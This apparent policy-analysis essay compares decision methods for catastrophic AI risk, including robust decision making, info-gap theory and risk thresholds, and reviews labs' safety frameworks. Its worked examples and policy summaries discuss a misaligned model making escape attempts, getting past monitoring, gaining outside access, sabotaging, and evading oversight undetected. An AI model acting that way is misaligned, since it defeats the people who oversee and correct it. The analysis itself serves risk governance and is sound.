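Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks as unjustified in theory and too indeterminate in practice. He also rejects its main support, the idea that some probabilities cannot be quantified. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King hold that people can discuss catastrophes such as pandemics or "our subjection to robots" only through stories. Phillips-Robins replies with Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they assigned probabilities to events, whether or not they admit it. For example, someone who says nobody can quantify the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but still takes the train to work, is treating that chance as negligible.

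A related argument is that if a person's bets don't follow the rules of probability, an opponent can sell them a set of bets that is certain to lose. Critics answer that a sensible person could refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins accepts that people can refuse bets, but a pedestrian at a crossing must either cross or wait, and a policymaker is in the same position.

This argument does not fully support his conclusion. With $10 trillion at stake, a developer that keeps its model acts as if the quarterly probability of catastrophe were below 1 in 160,000. But it would make the same choice whether it had carefully estimated the probability at 1 in 10 million or had never considered it.

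Phillips-Robins also argued in 2022 that cost-benefit analysis was too entrenched in US government to replace. That argument is weaker now that Dobkin and colleagues have found that legal arguments are displacing cost-benefit analysis in federal rulemaking.

### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000. RDM analysts use computer simulations to test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, whereas traditional scenario planners write detailed stories about two or three.

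*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with a study by David Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. Robalino and Lempert first built a model of an economy in which many different people and firms decide how to use energy. They chose to compare a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They used data and theory to set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity in the model.

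The ranges allowed too many combinations to test, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest. The analysts identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, varied those and held the others at their averages. They scored each policy by its regret in each future, looking for one with low regret in all of them. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and the new technology either became cheaper at scale or spread as people learned from using it. The last step in such a study is to search the full set of combinations for cases that would overturn the result.

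A small version for the deployment example has 48 futures, made up of every combination of these values:

- a quarterly probability of catastrophe from keeping the model of 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000
- a loss of $1 trillion, $10 trillion or $100 trillion
- a restriction that removes either 80% or 40% of the risk
- a withdrawal that moves either none or half of the danger to a rival.

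An option counts as acceptable in a future if its expected loss is within $100 million of the best option's.

| Option | Futures in which it is best | Futures in which it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 30 | 36 |
| Restrict | 13 | 43 |
| Withdraw | 5 | 5 |

Robust satisficing means preferring an option that does well enough across a wide range of futures. It favours restricting the model because that is acceptable in more futures than keeping it, even though keeping it is best in most of them.

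The simulation also shows when each option fails. Keeping the model is unacceptable only in the 12 futures where its expected loss is at least $1 billion. Restricting it fails in five of those 12, and in four of the five, withdrawing it would have eliminated the danger. Analysts use such failures to design new options. For example, the developer could restrict the model at once and withdraw it if the restriction proved weak. In the safer futures, the developer would then pay for an unnecessary withdrawal, so the next round of simulations might test a stricter trigger.

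New rounds can also reveal dangers that nobody had considered, although some will always remain. An option that works well in many known futures may be more likely to work well in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument but are not sure they would endorse it. The argument seems weak when the danger is a misaligned model, which might look for a route that its developer had overlooked.

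### Two challenges to robust satisficing

Mogensen and Thorstad's first challenge is that a measure of robustness seems to be an implicit probability. The restriction is acceptable in 43 of the 48 futures, or 90%, but that percentage matters only if each future deserves equal weight. If the developer adds a fourth possible loss, the $80 quadrillion for human extinction, the share falls to 47 of 64 futures, or 73%, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

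They suggest that this objection may be answerable. One possible reply is to introduce probabilities openly at the end of the analysis. Robalino and Lempert calculated which policy did best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departed from standard assumptions about learning and scale. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. A government could then judge whether its own probabilities fell in that range, as in a break-even analysis. This reply works if RDM only informs the decision, as Lempert and colleagues sometimes describe it, but it doesn't justify choosing the option with the highest count.

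The other challenge is to explain why a decision-maker should settle for an option that is good enough. Someone could care about robustness and still look for the best performance across all the futures. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most votes wins.

If each of the original 48 futures had a single vote, keeping the model would win because it is the best option in 30. Under approval voting, restricting the model would win because it is acceptable in 43. The analogy makes the rule more appealing, because an option that is tolerable in almost every future should not lose just because it is seldom the best. But the result depends on where the developer sets the standard for acceptability. If an option had to come within $40 million of the best one, keeping the model would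 be acceptable in 36 futures and restricting it in only 19.

Counting failures also leaves out their size. In one of the 64 futures that include extinction, restricting the model is $4.8 trillion worse in expectation than withdrawing it, but this counts the same as a failure in which the restriction falls short by $150 million. This keeps vast losses from dominating the decision, since raising the extinction loss from $80 quadrillion to $10⁵⁷ would not change any of the counts. However, most people would want to consider how large a failure is.

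### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory, which measures how wrong an estimate can be before an option becomes unacceptable. The decision-maker starts with a best estimate and sets the highest expected loss they will accept, M. A simple version for the deployment example is

> Robustness of option *a* = the largest *h* for which EL(*a*, *h* × best estimate) ≤ M

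The developer picks the most robust option. With $1 trillion at stake and a best estimate of 1 in 100,000, the table shows how many times higher the true probability could be.

| Highest acceptable expected loss | Keep | Restrict | Withdraw | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | 6 times | 5 times | Never acceptable | Keep |
| $100 million | 10 times | 25 times | Never acceptable | Restrict |
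| $500 million | 50 times | 225 times | Always acceptable | Withdraw |

Under ordinary expected loss, the developer would keep the model unrestricted if a catastrophe were estimated to cost $1 trillion. If the developer can tolerate an expected loss of $100 million, info-gap theory favours restricting the model, because the estimates can then be further off before the expected loss exceeds that limit. Oddly, a developer that can tolerate $500 million would choose withdrawal, the most expensive option, because it is the only one whose cost is certain.

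The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich criticises the theory for measuring robustness outwards from an estimate that may be worthless. The theory suits an engineer who has a rough estimate better than a developer who has none. If the developer has no good reason to start from 1 in 100,000, it learns little from finding that an option can survive a 25-fold error in that number.

### Risk limits in other industries

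A risk limit is a fixed ceiling on the probability or frequency of a specified harm, whatever the benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from several industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 risk of death per year. A risk below 1 in a million per year is "broadly acceptable".

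The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. Core damage does not necessarily kill anyone, because the containment building may hold, as it largely did at Three Mile Island. Engineers can estimate the frequency of core damage more easily than the number of deaths that might follow.

These limits do not transfer easily to AI. Suppose a regulator applied the aviation limit to each hour a copy of a model runs. One copy running continuously could have about a 2-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a quarter, close to the figure for the restricted model. A million copies, each at that limit, would cause about two catastrophes per quarter on average.

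The UK nuclear limit has a different problem, because it concerns the risk to one person. If the catastrophe in the deployment example is extinction, keeping the model exposes each person to a risk of about 4 in 100,000 per year. That is below the level the UK treats as unacceptable for a nuclear plant, even though everyone would die together. Engineers often account for the number of deaths by setting lower permitted frequencies for accidents that would kill more people.

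Aviation and nuclear engineers can support their estimates with data on components and a good understanding of how they fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats similarly rigorous safety arguments as a goal. OpenAI says they are hard to achieve because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

### The price inside a limit

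A risk limit implies a price on catastrophe, even if it doesn't state one. In the deployment example, a ceiling of 1 in a million per quarter rules out both keeping the model (10 in a million) and restricting it (2 in a million), so the developer must withdraw it. Expected loss supports withdrawal only if the catastrophe would cost more than $225 trillion, the upper break-even loss. Anyone who defends this ceiling on cost-benefit grounds must believe the loss is at least that large.

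| Quarterly ceiling | Cheapest option allowed | Losses for which expected loss gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | Keep | Below $6.25 trillion |
| 1 in 200,000 | Restrict | $6.25 trillion to $225 trillion |
| 1 in a million | Withdraw | Above $225 trillion |

The implied price also changes with the cost of compliance. If withdrawing the model cost $50 billion, the same 1-in-a-million ceiling would pass a cost-benefit test only if the losses exceeded about $25 quadrillion. A uniform limit can therefore force one company to spend far more than another to prevent the same expected harm.

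A fixed risk limit gives a company that already meets it no reason to reduce the risk further. For example, a ceiling of 1 in a million does not require a company to make a $1,000 change that would halve a risk of 0.9 in a million. UK nuclear regulation addresses this by requiring operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so they must still compare costs and benefits when the risk is below the ceiling.

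The bottom of the UK scale labels some risks broadly acceptable because they are small, but a 1-in-a-million risk of killing everyone is very different from a 1-in-a-million risk of killing one person. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. He proposes telling agencies not to ignore a catastrophic risk only because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold.

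### Giving safety absolute priority

Some people would go further than setting a limit and always put safety before cost. The developer would then choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and consider cost only to break a tie. This rule in effect treats catastrophe as an infinite loss, so the developer would withdraw the model whether its quarterly risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10⁴⁰.

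In practice, two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so cost would almost never matter. Even a model that had passed every test would have to stay out of service if that lowered the risk at all. Amodei writes that developers can never reduce the risks to zero, though he thinks they can make them very small.

A risk limit is a more moderate form of this priority, because safety comes before everything else only until the risk falls below the limit, and then other considerations count too. But somebody has to choose the limit, and the reasons for choosing 1 in a million over 1 in 100,000 will probably include what must be given up to meet each one.

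### How separate limits add up

A risk limit on each model does not cap the total risk, because the total grows with the number of models. If ten developers each ran five models, each with exactly a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe per quarter, and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 20,000 per quarter and about 1 in 500 over ten years. To keep the total at 1 in a million per quarter, a regulator would have to hold each of the 50 models to 1 in 50 million, and lower that limit whenever a new model appeared.

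A single developer cannot enforce a limit on total risk. Anthropic has dropped its unconditional commitment on its own risk, but it still promises in its policy to delay development and release if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

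The policy also makes it harder to approve a model on the grounds that others are just as dangerous. Normally the chief executive and another senior official approve the company's risk reports. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too.

### The case for and against limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues think risk limits, which they call risk thresholds, could bring companies' decisions closer to what society wants. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an inconvenient estimate. The company also has to act on the estimate instead of just recording it. Because a limit specifies a result rather than particular safety measures, companies can replace today's measures when they find better ones.

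They also expect limits to make companies' safety spending more consistent, and they are right if companies would otherwise react to whichever danger is in the news. But companies under the same limit can still pay very different amounts for the same reduction in risk, as the $50 billion withdrawal showed.

The main objection to a fixed limit is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. The developer in the earlier deployment example calculated its risk by multiplying four numbers. It could bring the restricted model's risk from 2 in a million to 1 in a million by lowering each number by only 16%, and an outsider would struggle to show that any of the lower numbers was wrong.

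General-purpose AI is also harder to regulate with risk limits than a single-purpose machine, because the same model can help both attackers and defenders. Whoever sets a limit has to decide how much weight to give benefits and the cost of safety measures, and how to handle uncertainty in both. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make those choices.

For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do rather than how much harm it is likely to cause. A test can show whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, but not how often someone will use it to cause a disaster. They would use risk limits to help set the capability thresholds, but would not base any decision on a risk limit alone.

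The deployment example shows how this could work. Suppose the regulator's ceiling is 1 in a million per quarter. The developer expects the restricted model to make 0.1 escape attempts, 1 in 50 of which gets past monitoring, and it thinks 1 in 100 of those that then gain outside access will end in catastrophe. To meet the ceiling, no more than 5% of the attempts that get past monitoring can gain outside access:

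> 0.1 × 1/50 × 0.05 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

The developer can therefore set a capability threshold of 5% and test the model against it. The current rate is 10%, so the model needs stronger safeguards. The threshold is easier to check than the overall risk, but it still depends on the other three numbers. If the model made twice as many attempts, the right threshold would be 2.5%.

Regulators also use the amount of computation in a model's training to help decide which models to examine more closely. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Koessler and colleagues consider this a poor measure of danger, but regulators can check it early and easily.

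### What companies and the EU use now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. The main policies now rely on capability thresholds.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic's original policy tied required protections to levels of capability. The company promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, instead sets out what the whole industry should do at several thresholds. One is AI that could replace the scarce experts now needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Another is a doubling of the speed of AI progress, plausibly caused by AI doing the research.

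At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting, they should argue that it will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "substantially". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. In its risk reports, Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

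Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to an expected-loss calculation. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes how the company divides the expected harm from misalignment into categories and splits some of them into factors to multiply together. Anthropic rates most of these factors in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and widespread "very unlikely", and judges that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe.

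Verbal ratings like these are hard to multiply. If "low" can mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the product of three low probabilities could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The ratings may also be wrong together because, as the LessWrong post points out, many depend on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to act against oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is false, finding no evidence of several kinds of misalignment is much less reassuring.

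Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The new rating shows that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or increased a hundredfold. In the deployment example, doubling the risk of a $1 trillion loss would not change the best option, but increasing it a hundredfold would justify restricting the model.

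OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" as enough capability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as enough to create new ones. In September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The classification required stronger safeguards but did not prevent release.

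To meet its legal obligations, OpenAI uses a separate framework with three tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, weapons, and loss of control. In the top tier for loss of control, a model can act alone for long periods and evade human control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory. OpenAI will not release a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it does not say what probability would be acceptable. It sometimes adds a safety margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out.

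The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. Under the EU's code of practice, developers also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. They may add estimates of risk and must leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Developers choose the tiers themselves, so the code does not set a common limit.

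Capability thresholds are popular because developers can test for them. They can indicate when a model needs stronger protection, but not how much risk is tolerable once that protection is in place. Two developers could find the same capability, install safeguards that differ tenfold in reliability, and both call the remaining risk acceptable.

Even a capability threshold can be hard to apply. The evaluation organisation METR had access to confidential data when it examined Anthropic's August assessment of AI systems that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

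At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Amodei announced the decision in an essay (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Holding back a new model is usually easier than withdrawing one that customers already rely on. The company can reverse the decision later, but it will have to judge when its safety measures have caught up.
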